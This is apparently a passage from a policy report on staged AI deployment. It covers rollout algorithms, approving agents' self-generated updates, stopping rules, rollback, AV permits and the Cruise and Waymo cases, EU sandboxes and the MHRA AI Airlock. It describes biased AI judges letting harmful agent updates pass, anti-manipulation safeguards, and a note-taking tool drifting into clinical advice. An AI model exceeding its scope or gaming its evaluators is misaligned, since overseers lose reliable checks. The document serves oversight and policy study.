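Staff can review every case at 300 cases a day. At 1,644 a day, they can review only 36.5% of cases, and 85% of 36.5% is 31%. The company could expand to 920 cases a day with its present staff. To reach 1,644, it would need to be able to review 1,451 cases a day.

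Other designs fail for different reasons. If staff had to approve every refund, the queue would grow by 1,044 cases a day. An audit after payment stops no bad payments, although it may recover some of the money. Automated checks that send suspicious cases to staff have the highest net value, about $2.01 million a year, but their expected loss of $333,033 is 11% over the limit.

The company could meet the limit by using the automated checks on only 1,400 cases a day. The expected loss would fall by about $49,000, but the company's net value, which already accounts for that loss, would fall by about $298,000. If the company bears the loss itself, the reduction is not worthwhile, and it should ask whether it set the limit too low. The limit is easier to defend if customers bear the loss.

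Srivastava also requires the company to show that its checks work as well as the design assumes. The company must test whether staff catch planted cases at the proposed scope, unless it can justify using results from a smaller one. The calculation uses the lowest catch rate consistent with the results. If the design looks adequate but there is too little evidence, the company extends the trial.

Expansion can also change *q*. In another of Srivastava's illustrations, a claimant gains 2 units from an undetected false claim, loses 3 if caught and gains 0.3 from an honest claim. Fraud is more profitable than honesty when the chance of detection is below (2 − 0.3)/(2 + 3), or 34%. With 600 reviews a day, this happens once there are more than 1,500 cases a day.

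The company has to supply *q* and *l*, and the check does not test them. If each escaped attempt cost $100 instead of $200, the automated design would pass at full volume. A trial should therefore measure what mistakes cost as well as how often they happen. *L* is an average, so it is a poor guide to a rare disaster, which needs its own stopping rule.

### Letting an algorithm set the next stage

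Software companies often release an update to a growing share of randomly chosen users and compare them with users who still have the old version. Many use rough guidelines to decide how much to increase the share at each step. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) proposes an algorithm to calculate the increase.

The company first sets a loss budget for the whole release and the chance it will accept of exceeding that budget. It then divides this chance among the stages. With a total of 5% and ten equal stages, each stage gets about 0.5%, because 0.995 to the tenth power is about 0.95. After each stage, the algorithm estimates how much the update has gained or lost per user, how uncertain that estimate is and how much of the budget remains. It then chooses the largest number of users for the next stage that keeps the chance of exceeding the budget within that stage's share.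 It never gives the update to more than half the users, since an even split makes the comparison most precise. If no number of users meets the limit, the algorithm returns zero and the release halts.

The stages grow as more data makes the estimate of the update's effect more precise. In a simplified example, $5,000 of the budget remains, the update is estimated to make no difference, and the standard error of that estimate is $2 per user. The chance of losing $5.14 or more per user is about 0.5%, so the next stage can include about 970 users. If more data cuts the standard error to $0.50, the next stage can include about 3,900. The full algorithm also accounts for random differences between users and uncertainty about past losses.

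In simulations with four kinds of data, the release exceeded its budget in about 1.2% of runs, below the 5% allowed. The algorithm failed to control the risk when the update's effect kept getting worse with each stage, because it relies on the next stage resembling earlier ones. Li and colleagues found that saving some of the budget for later stages makes the whole release faster if an update is likely to do badly at first and then improve.

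They also compared the algorithm with a real six-stage release at LinkedIn, using simulated users based on the company's group statistics. LinkedIn's staff had chosen their schedule by judgement, and it was roughly what the algorithm would have produced if it had held back part of its budget.

The budget covers the sum of gains and losses, so small benefits to thousands of users can cancel out a serious injury to one. This may be acceptable for the layout of a web page, but for a medical program the company would need a separate rule for serious harm, under which gains elsewhere cannot offset it.

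### Approving updates to an agent

Some agents propose changes to their own instructions, memory or tools, so a developer may face this decision every week. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) sets out a scheme for deciding which changes to keep.

Suppose a refund agent rewrites its instructions after reading customers' complaints. The shop freezes the new version and tests it on cases that weren't used to write it. Before seeing the results, the shop must choose at least one goal and a minimum improvement, such as raising the share of correct refunds by five percentage points. It must also list the abilities it wants to protect, such as spotting fraud, and set a limit on how much each may decline. The new version passes if the evidence shows that it meets at least one goal, keeps every protected ability within its limit, and obeys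 every fixed rule, such as a ban on new payment permissions.

The shop then runs a canary release, in which the new version handles a small share of real requests. The agent may not change itself during this period, because the shop would then be watching a version it had not tested. If the canary release meets the criteria set for it, the new version replaces the old one. Otherwise the shop restores the old version.

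To guard against gradual decline, the scheme compares each update's protected abilities with those of a fixed reference version. If each update could score two points lower than the one before, ten updates could lower the score by 20 points. When the shop replaces the reference, it has to test the new one against the old and add any permitted loss to a running total.

An AI model that grades the agent's answers may prefer the new version's style. To correct for this, the shop has a trusted procedure, such as a panel of people, grade a separate sample, and uses those grades to estimate how much the AI judge exaggerates the improvement. It then subtracts the highest plausible exaggeration from the result.

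Each proposed update is another chance for a bad version to pass by luck, so Lonkar divides the total error allowance among all future proposals. The first gets about 61% of it, the second 15% and the tenth 0.6%. The allowance never runs out, but later proposals need more test cases. To be reasonably sure of recognising an update that beats a pass mark by ten points, the shop would need about 85,000 cases per measure for the first proposal and 232,000 for the hundredth. A small trial can't supply that many, so most would have to come from tests outside live use.

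Lonkar tested the scheme only in a simulation. When the judge overstated improvements by 25 points, a rule that didn't correct for this accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 series of ten proposals. The corrected rule accepted none, but with 5,000 cases in each sample it also rejected between a quarter and a half of the good updates.

The correction failed when the sample used to estimate the judge's bias was unrepresentative. The estimated exaggeration was five points when the true figure was 25, so updates that made the agent ten points worse appeared to make it ten points better. The rule accepted a harmful update in all 3,000 series. A developer should draw this sample from the same kind of work the agent will do, and recheck the judge when that work changes.

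### Stopping rules

Stopping rules should depend on how bad an event is as well as how often it happens. For a program that sorts X-rays, a hospital could use rules like these:

| Event | Response | Who can order it | Before restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient suffers serious harm, or the program acts outside its scope | Stop the program everywhere | Any supervisor, or an automatic control | Find the cause, test the repair and get approval from outside the project |
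| A dangerous error that staff catch in time | Pause that type of scan | The supervisor on duty | Review similar cases and explain the error |
| Three lesser errors within 100 scans | Return to the previous stage | The supervisor on duty | Complete that stage again |
| One or two lesser errors within 100 scans | Continue and record them | Nobody needs to act | Not applicable |

The hospital can calculate how often the third rule would cause a false alarm. If an error rate of 1% is acceptable, a program with that rate has about an 8% chance of making three or more errors in 100 scans. A program with a 5% error rate has about an 88% chance. A limit of two errors would catch more bad programs but set back the acceptable one about 26% of the time. Because the rule counts errors over a fixed number of scans, staff can check the count after every scan without changing these figures. They would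 have to recalculate the figures if they applied the rule to each successive group of 100 scans.

One person should be able to stop the trial, but restarting it should take more than one person. OpenAI's new rule on serious alerts similarly puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue.

Some failures leave no time for discussion. An Australian government standard for AI in public agencies requires phased roll-outs (*Statement 35*) and recommends automatic return to the last stable version after critical failures that the agency has defined in advance (*Statement 36*). People decide how to respond to other failures. This division is sensible, but an automatic rule can't cover failures that nobody has defined, so a supervisor also needs authority to stop the system for reasons the agency didn't specify.

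### Rolling back

Returning to an earlier version, called rollback, requires more than reinstalling the old software. Lonkar suggests keeping the previous settings, a copy of the agent's memory, and a record of the tools and data formats it used. If the new refund agent has saved customer notes in a new format, the old agent may be unable to read them. The shop should practise the full rollback before the trial begins. It should also decide what happens to half-finished tasks, since a refund that one version has approved but the other has not yet paid could easily be lost or paid twice.

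Rollback doesn't undo what the system has already done. If the agent sent 40 payments to the wrong accounts, the shop has to trace them, pay the right customers and perhaps write off the money. Lonkar calls these steps compensating actions. To take them, the shop needs a log that links each payment to the version that made it, and someone with the time and authority to do the work.

Before the trial, the developer should list every action that it can't reverse or compensate for. It can then keep those actions in shadow running, require a person's approval for them, or delay them. For example, if the system holds payments for 24 hours, a supervisor who notices a fault in the afternoon can still cancel that morning's payments.

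Neither delay nor compensation can repair some injuries, such as the liver failure that fialuridine caused. If a trial could cause such an injury, each stage should last longer than the injury would probably take to appear.

### How fast to expand

Engineers and economists disagree about how much a developer should know before expanding a trial. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) accepts that a company must put driverless cars on the road before it can be confident that they are safe enough, because only large-scale driving can provide that confidence.

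If a company has gathered 100 million miles of road data, an event that happens on average once every 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the data. If there are 200 such kinds of event, about 74 will be missing, and together those would occur about once every 1.4 million miles. The company could have done everything practical and still often meet events that its data did not include.

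Koopman and Wagner would let the company proceed if its best estimate is that the cars are acceptably safe, even though the true risk might be higher. The company must also follow good engineering practice, use feedback from the road to reduce the uncertainty quickly, and investigate near misses instead of waiting for deaths. If a fault causes 50 near misses for every crash, the company will probably have a chance to repair it before anyone gets hurt. Koopman and Wagner apply the same conditions to small pilots, and they don't accept plans for a later update as an excuse for releasing a car with low standards.

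Learning from near misses works only if they are much more common than crashes and have the same causes, and if the company acts on them. Uber rarely looked at the footage of its safety drivers before the Tempe crash, so more driving would not have taught it much about how well they were paying attention.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a more cautious conclusion with an economic model of a whole society. In their model, a new technology makes output grow faster but may prove disastrous, and some industries that had adopted it could not then go back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none will come. The best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later.

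In their example, the initial chance that the technology is disastrous is 20%. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the industries using the technology can't abandon it. By their formula, the chance that a disaster is still to come falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. The faster-growing technology spreads more slowly because its damage would grow with its abilities, while delay sacrifices little compared with its very large future benefits. These numbers are illustrative, so the 40 and 60 years are not forecasts.

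Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, traces much of this caution to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how many industries use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning". If people can learn only from use, they learn nothing by waiting, so adopting sooner may be better.

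His model has two periods. Suppose that full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period, and that a harmful technology also does damage of 4. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If nobody could learn anything, adoption would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm was below 25%. Now suppose that full use in the first period would reveal any harm, and that people could then abandon the technology. With a chance of harm *p*, the expected payoff is:

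1 − 4*p* + 0.9 × (1 − *p*)

This is positive when *p* is below about 39%. (The threshold formula in the January 2024 version gives 61%, but it has a sign error and doesn't match the payoff in the proof.) Trying a technology that looks like a bad bet can therefore be right, because people can drop it if it turns out badly and keep it if it turns out well.

The table applies Gans's equations to the same example. It shows how much of the economy should adopt in the first period.

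| How people discover harm | If they can undo adoption | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | All of it, whether the chance of harm is 20% or 28% | 69% if the chance of harm is 20%, 42% if it is 28% |
| In a laboratory, which finds any harm half the time | All of it at 20%, none at 28% | None at either |

Irreversible harm calls for more caution in both rows. The two sides differ over whether anyone can discover the harm without adopting the technology, and the answer depends on the harm. Laboratories can measure a model's ability to break into computers before its release, so the case for waiting for the result is strong. They can't show how students will change their study habits over several years with AI, and a delay that produces no new evidence only postpones the benefits.

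Gans assumes that the chance of discovering harm equals the share of the economy that adopts the technology, so a trial with 1% of users would have only a 1% chance of finding it. This is too pessimistic for many faults. If a harm occurs once in 1,000 uses, 3,000 uses will reveal it about 95% of the time, regardless of the size of the eventual market. A limited trial can then provide most of the knowledge that a full release would, with very little of the exposure to harm. The assumption is more realistic for harms that depend on scale, such as mass unemployment.

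Acemoglu and Lensman say that early adoption may help people learn or may increase the risk, and they suggest that later research examine trying a technology in a few industries first. They also show that temporarily barring a technology from the most dangerous industries can be better than letting firms choose freely, because firms ignore some of the harm they cause to others. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models learning from both use and waiting. It favours speed limits that adapt over time, since limiting adoption now preserves the option of halting later if the technology proves too dangerous.

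*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a policy much like a limited trial. A regulator decides whether to release an algorithm immediately or test it in a restricted setting. If it is tested, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. In the paper's model, this works better than taxing the expected harm, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each one believes. The policy depends on the regulator being willing to withdraw an algorithm after the developer has spent money on the test and found customers who like it.

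## Legal permission and public inspection of trials

A regulator can withdraw a product after a bad test only if the law gives it that power. Governments have overseen limited trials in three main ways. Under a permit system, the developer needs official permission for each stage. In a regulatory sandbox, which is a legal arrangement rather than a closed computing environment, a regulator supervises the trial and offers the developer advice or relief from some rules. Utah created such a sandbox when it let software renew prescriptions, and Japan's special zones for robots are an older, similar arrangement. Under voluntary early access, a developer lets the government examine a system before other outsiders use it.

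### California's staged permits

A company that wants to run driverless cars in California needs three permits in turn, the first for testing with a driver in the seat, the second for testing with the seat empty, and the third for commercial service. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the current rules, which the department adopted in April 2026. Light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase. Vehicles over 10,000 pounds, which the state previously excluded, must complete 500,000. Companies may carry members of the public during testing but can't charge them, which gives the companies a financial reason to reach the commercial stage.

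The mileage requirements are much too low to show that a car is safe. By the zero-failure bound, a car that drives 100,000 miles without injuring anyone could still have an injury rate of 3,000 per 100 million miles, about 39 times the human rate. Even after a million miles without an injury, its rate could be nearly four times the human rate.

The DMV therefore has to rely more on the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires the company to describe where and how it will use the cars, how it manages risk and how it responds to incidents. If the cars run without a driver, the company must also give the average and maximum delays in the link to its remote staff. The description may explain how testing covers unsafe situations that nobody has identified yet.

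California's DMV evaluates each safety case and may bring in outside experts, according to the law firm Covington's analysis, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). But the state's rules don't define "unreasonable risk", so two officials could reach different decisions on the same safety case. The federal road safety regulator, by contrast, has for nearly a decade only encouraged companies to publish self-assessments, which it neither approves nor comments on.

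The permit also fixes much of the operating scope. A company needs a new approval for any of seven kinds of change, including changes to the level of automation and the days of operation, and each can require more test miles and an updated safety case. This makes it harder to expand a trial quietly, but it could also discourage useful changes if approval takes months.

Companies must report collisions, miles driven, system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking, which may reveal near misses. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when they see one of its cars break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond. Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and companies must then order their fleets out within two minutes.

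The DMV can revoke a permit or impose narrower limits on fleet size, location, speed or weather. It can act before finishing a full investigation if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before the investigation could finish.

### A suspension and a restriction

The DMV's best-known suspension came under the previous rules. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, partly on the grounds that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a driver. The DMV said the video Cruise first showed officials ended before the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. A regulator that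 depends on a company's records needs a penalty for withholding them, and suspending the company's permit is a severe penalty.

On 11 November 2026 the DMV took a milder measure against Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, by barring its driverless cars from all California freeways. Three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the company can return once it shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Until then, it plans to keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, which in effect returns freeway driving to the first stage.

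Waymo had already paused its freeway service in May because of construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars. The DMV said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's repairs. The permit system did not ensure that the first repair worked, but it let officials act on the second failure before anyone was injured. Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, according to Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), so an official who looked only at that rate would have missed the problem.

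The California DMV's authority ends at the state border. Waymo also stopped its driverless freeway trips outside California, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, but California could not have forced it to do so. The rules may also change. The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, has sued the DMV over driverless heavy trucks, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*.

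### European sandboxes and real-world tests

The EU's AI Act of 2024 offers developers two routes to a supervised trial. The first is a regulatory sandbox run by a national authority. The developer and authority agree on a plan, and the authority advises on risks and how to comply with the Act. The authority can suspend the tests if it finds a significant risk that nobody can effectively reduce. At the end it writes an exit report, which the developer can use to speed up the checks required before sale.

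A developer that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined under the Act for breaches during the trial. It still has to pay for harm to third parties, as Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) also notes.

The second route is testing in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. Suppose a company wants to try a program that ranks job applicants, which the Act classes as high-risk. The main conditions are:

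| Matter | Rule |
|---|---|
| Plan | The company submits a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority |
| Approval | The authority must approve the plan, but 30 days of silence counts as approval unless national law rules this out |
| Consent | Applicants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason |
| Time limit | Six months, with one possible extension of six months |
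| Supervision | Qualified people oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the program's output |
| Power to stop | The authority can inspect without warning and can change, suspend or end the test |
| Harm | The company must report serious incidents, and is liable for damage under ordinary liability law |

Police and other law enforcement bodies may test without consent if asking for it would prevent the test, but then the test must not harm the people involved.

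These rules turn several of Van de Poel's ethical conditions into legal duties, including those on information, withdrawal, reversibility and compensation. The weakest rule is approval by silence, because an understaffed authority could let a risky test begin without reading the plan. Reversing a decision can also be difficult, because by the time the company reconsiders an applicant whom the program ranked too low, somebody else may have the job. A six-month limit protects applicants from an endless trial but is too short to show whether the people the program favoured stay in their jobs.

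The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, changed both routes. The Act originally allowed real-world testing outside a sandbox only for systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in recruitment, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* reports that the Omnibus widened this option from 2 August 2026. The European Commission had proposed extending it to AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

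Legislators also agreed to give national authorities another year to build their sandboxes, moving the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027 (Your AI Reference's *EU AI Act omnibus political agreement*). The Omnibus adds a sandbox for the whole EU, with priority for smaller companies (ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026)). Under the Commission's proposal, the EU's AI Office would run it from 2028 (CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). Shaping Tomorrow expects a few countries, led by Spain, to run serious programmes and others to set up sandboxes mainly to meet the deadline.

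The Omnibus also delayed the main duties for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament, they apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to safety components in products. Until the duties take effect, the company with the recruitment program can sell it without meeting them, although data protection and discrimination law still apply. The company therefore has less reason to accept a supervised test, which would carry more conditions than an ordinary sale.

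### Britain's AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, has run a sandbox called the AI Airlock since 2024 to find out where existing rules fit medical AI badly. MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) states that the Airlock is "not a route to market". Even its "real-world" tests do not use a product's output in decisions about patients, so they are at most shadow runs.

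The pilot received 40 applications, and four products completed it, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). One was AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, a program that looks up official clinical guidelines before it answers a medical question. None of its 436 answers contained invented information, while a general model without the guidelines invented information 23 times. Looking up the source clearly helped, but SmartGuideline's true rate of invented answers could be as high as 0.7%.

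Another company, Newton's Tree, monitored how often hospital staff agreed with AI programs that read chest X-rays. The rate stayed fairly stable in Leeds but rose over time in Glasgow, which may mean that readers there had begun to accept the AI's suggestions too easily. All four Glasgow readers were trainees working irregular hours, including night shifts. In Leeds, three of the four readers had more than ten years' experience, and all four worked in the daytime. The difference in agreement fits what is known about automation bias. But with four readers at each hospital, one person could account for much of the difference, and the analysis was not yet complete.

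The other two projects dealt with how to judge an AI system. Philips generated 4,000 artificial radiology reports with a language model and had a language model help grade them. The MHRA warned that one model could repeat another's mistakes instead of catching them. Philips also used the same dataset for training and testing, and ran out of time to check whether the program's summaries were clinically correct. OncoFlow, whose software suggests cancer treatments, surveyed clinicians and found that only one was comfortable accepting a recommendation without any reasoning. That is a good reason to provide explanations, but it isn't evidence that they help clinicians catch errors.

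The second phase, from April 2025 to March 2026, covered seven products chosen from 51 applications. One was TORTUS, a program that listens to consultations and drafts clinical notes. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), about 39% of real notes contained signs of content outside the program's intended purpose, such as clinical advice, when safeguards were not active, and 20% still did when they were. A program approved for note-taking could therefore sometimes influence diagnosis without anyone having decided to expand its scope.

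TORTUS also had a safeguard against users who try to manipulate the program. It worked well in virtual tests but made no significant difference in real conditions, because doctors weren't trying to manipulate the program. Another safeguard, which removes invented content, worked in both settings. A regulator that had seen only the virtual tests would have overestimated how much the first safeguard helps in practice.

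Several products raised the question of when an update needs fresh permission. One answer is a predetermined change control plan, in which a regulator or independent assessor approves certain kinds of update in advance, together with the tests each must pass. NHS England drew up such a plan for a tool that summarises patients' hospital stays. The plan blocks any new version that makes up or leaves out too much information. DeepX Health, which makes a program that assesses skin lesions, explored using a plan to reduce clinicians' checks in stages. The MHRA found that this could change the device's risk considerably, even if the software stayed the same. A draft British regulation would allow these plans only for products that an independent assessor already oversees.

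MHRA's *AI Airlock* gives 6 October 2026 as the launch date of a third phase, which focuses on monitoring devices after they reach the market. This is a sensible next subject because neither earlier phase could show what happens when a product influences patients' care.

### Early access for the US government

When US officials asked OpenAI to limit the GPT-5.6 preview, they were still building the formal process that President Trump had ordered on 2 June 2026 in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

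Under the order, a developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together.

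The 30-day length was a compromise. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Thirty days is probably enough to run hacking tests, but those tests might not show, for example, that a model sometimes does more than an ordinary customer asked.

The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) argues that the institutions the order creates still have mandatory implications. Google has taken part in the voluntary process, but that doesn't show whether the government found anything that changed the release of Gemini 4 Argon.

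### Who can inspect, stop and pay

| | Who sees the data | Who can stop the trial | Who pays for harm | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California permits | The DMV, mostly from companies' reports | The DMV; emergency officials can clear an area | The company, which must prove it can pay | Notice before a deployment permit, and major restrictions |
| EU sandbox | The national authority | The national authority | The developer | The exit report, if both sides agree |
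| EU real-world test | The market surveillance authority, which can inspect without warning | The same authority | The developer | Usually nothing, unless the developer agrees |
| US early access | Federal agencies, under confidentiality rules | Nobody, under the order | Not covered by the order | Little, since the tests are classified |

California has the strictest rule on paying damages. Before testing, a company must show that it can cover them through insurance, its own funds or a bond. An earlier version of the California DMV's rules set the amount at $5 million. The EU makes the developer liable but doesn't require similar proof for these tests, so someone injured by a start-up's product could win in court and find that the company can't pay.

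Liability also helps only people who know what happened to them. A job applicant, unlike a pedestrian hit by a car, may never learn that a program misread their CV. Under the consent rules, the applicant at least knows that a test took place. These rules would help more if the public could see the EU's register of real-world tests, but the Act keeps those entries closed unless the developer agrees to open them.

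Some secrecy is justified, because details of a hacking test could help attackers, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. Neither reason applies to basic facts such as how many models the government examined, how long the examinations took and how often it asked for changes. The government could publish these facts once a year without revealing the tests.

The MHRA publishes long reports on the AI Airlock that include failures and limitations, but its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* states that the companies carried out all the second phase's virtual and real-world tests and analysed the results themselves. In the pilot, the MHRA's team never had access to the test datasets. This was reasonable for a programme meant to find gaps in the rules, but a hospital shouldn't treat the results as an official safety check.

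### Do sandboxes make products safer?

The Airlock's evaluations offer only indirect evidence. Researchers from the University of Nottingham interviewed 25 people involved in the pilot, and the research agency Woodnewton evaluated the second phase. Both found that participants valued the programme and learned from it. Companies said the pilot made them do safety work sooner, which could well have made their products safer, but neither evaluation measured harm to patients. Participants in the second phase also complained that the lessons had not yet become clear guidance.

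Comparing the Airlock's products with others on the market wouldn't reliably show the Airlock's effect, because the pilot favoured companies that already had data and test sites ready, and those companies may be more careful than most. A fairer method would select participants by lot from all suitable applicants, then compare errors and incident reports after launch between the products of selected and unselected applicants. Since only 11 products have completed the Airlock so far, even this would detect only a large effect.

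There is also little evidence on whether these schemes speed up approval. The Airlock was not designed to get products approved faster, and most of the EU's sandboxes are too new to judge. ACT, an industry association whose members would gain, predicts that companies in health, finance and education will benefit if the sandboxes are accessible.

Critics worry that sandboxes weaken protection by making regulators the developer's partners. An official who has spent months advising a company may find it hard to tell it that its product has failed. The Nottingham evaluation found a similar tension in the Airlock, where officials had to guide companies while staying independent of them. The EU adds to the risk by protecting cooperative developers from fines and letting their exit reports speed up later checks. One remedy is to have some officials advise the developer and others decide whether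 the trial may expand.

A sandbox adds protection if a company could otherwise legally run the same trial unsupervised, as Uber in effect did in Arizona. If the law would otherwise forbid the trial, the regulator should replace the protection that the waived rule provided. In Utah's first phase, doctors checked every prescription renewal, and these checks largely replaced the judgement of a prescribing doctor. Once doctors check only 5–10% of renewals, the other patients will depend on the program and their pharmacist, so the state needs much stronger evidence to allow that stage than it needed to start the trial.
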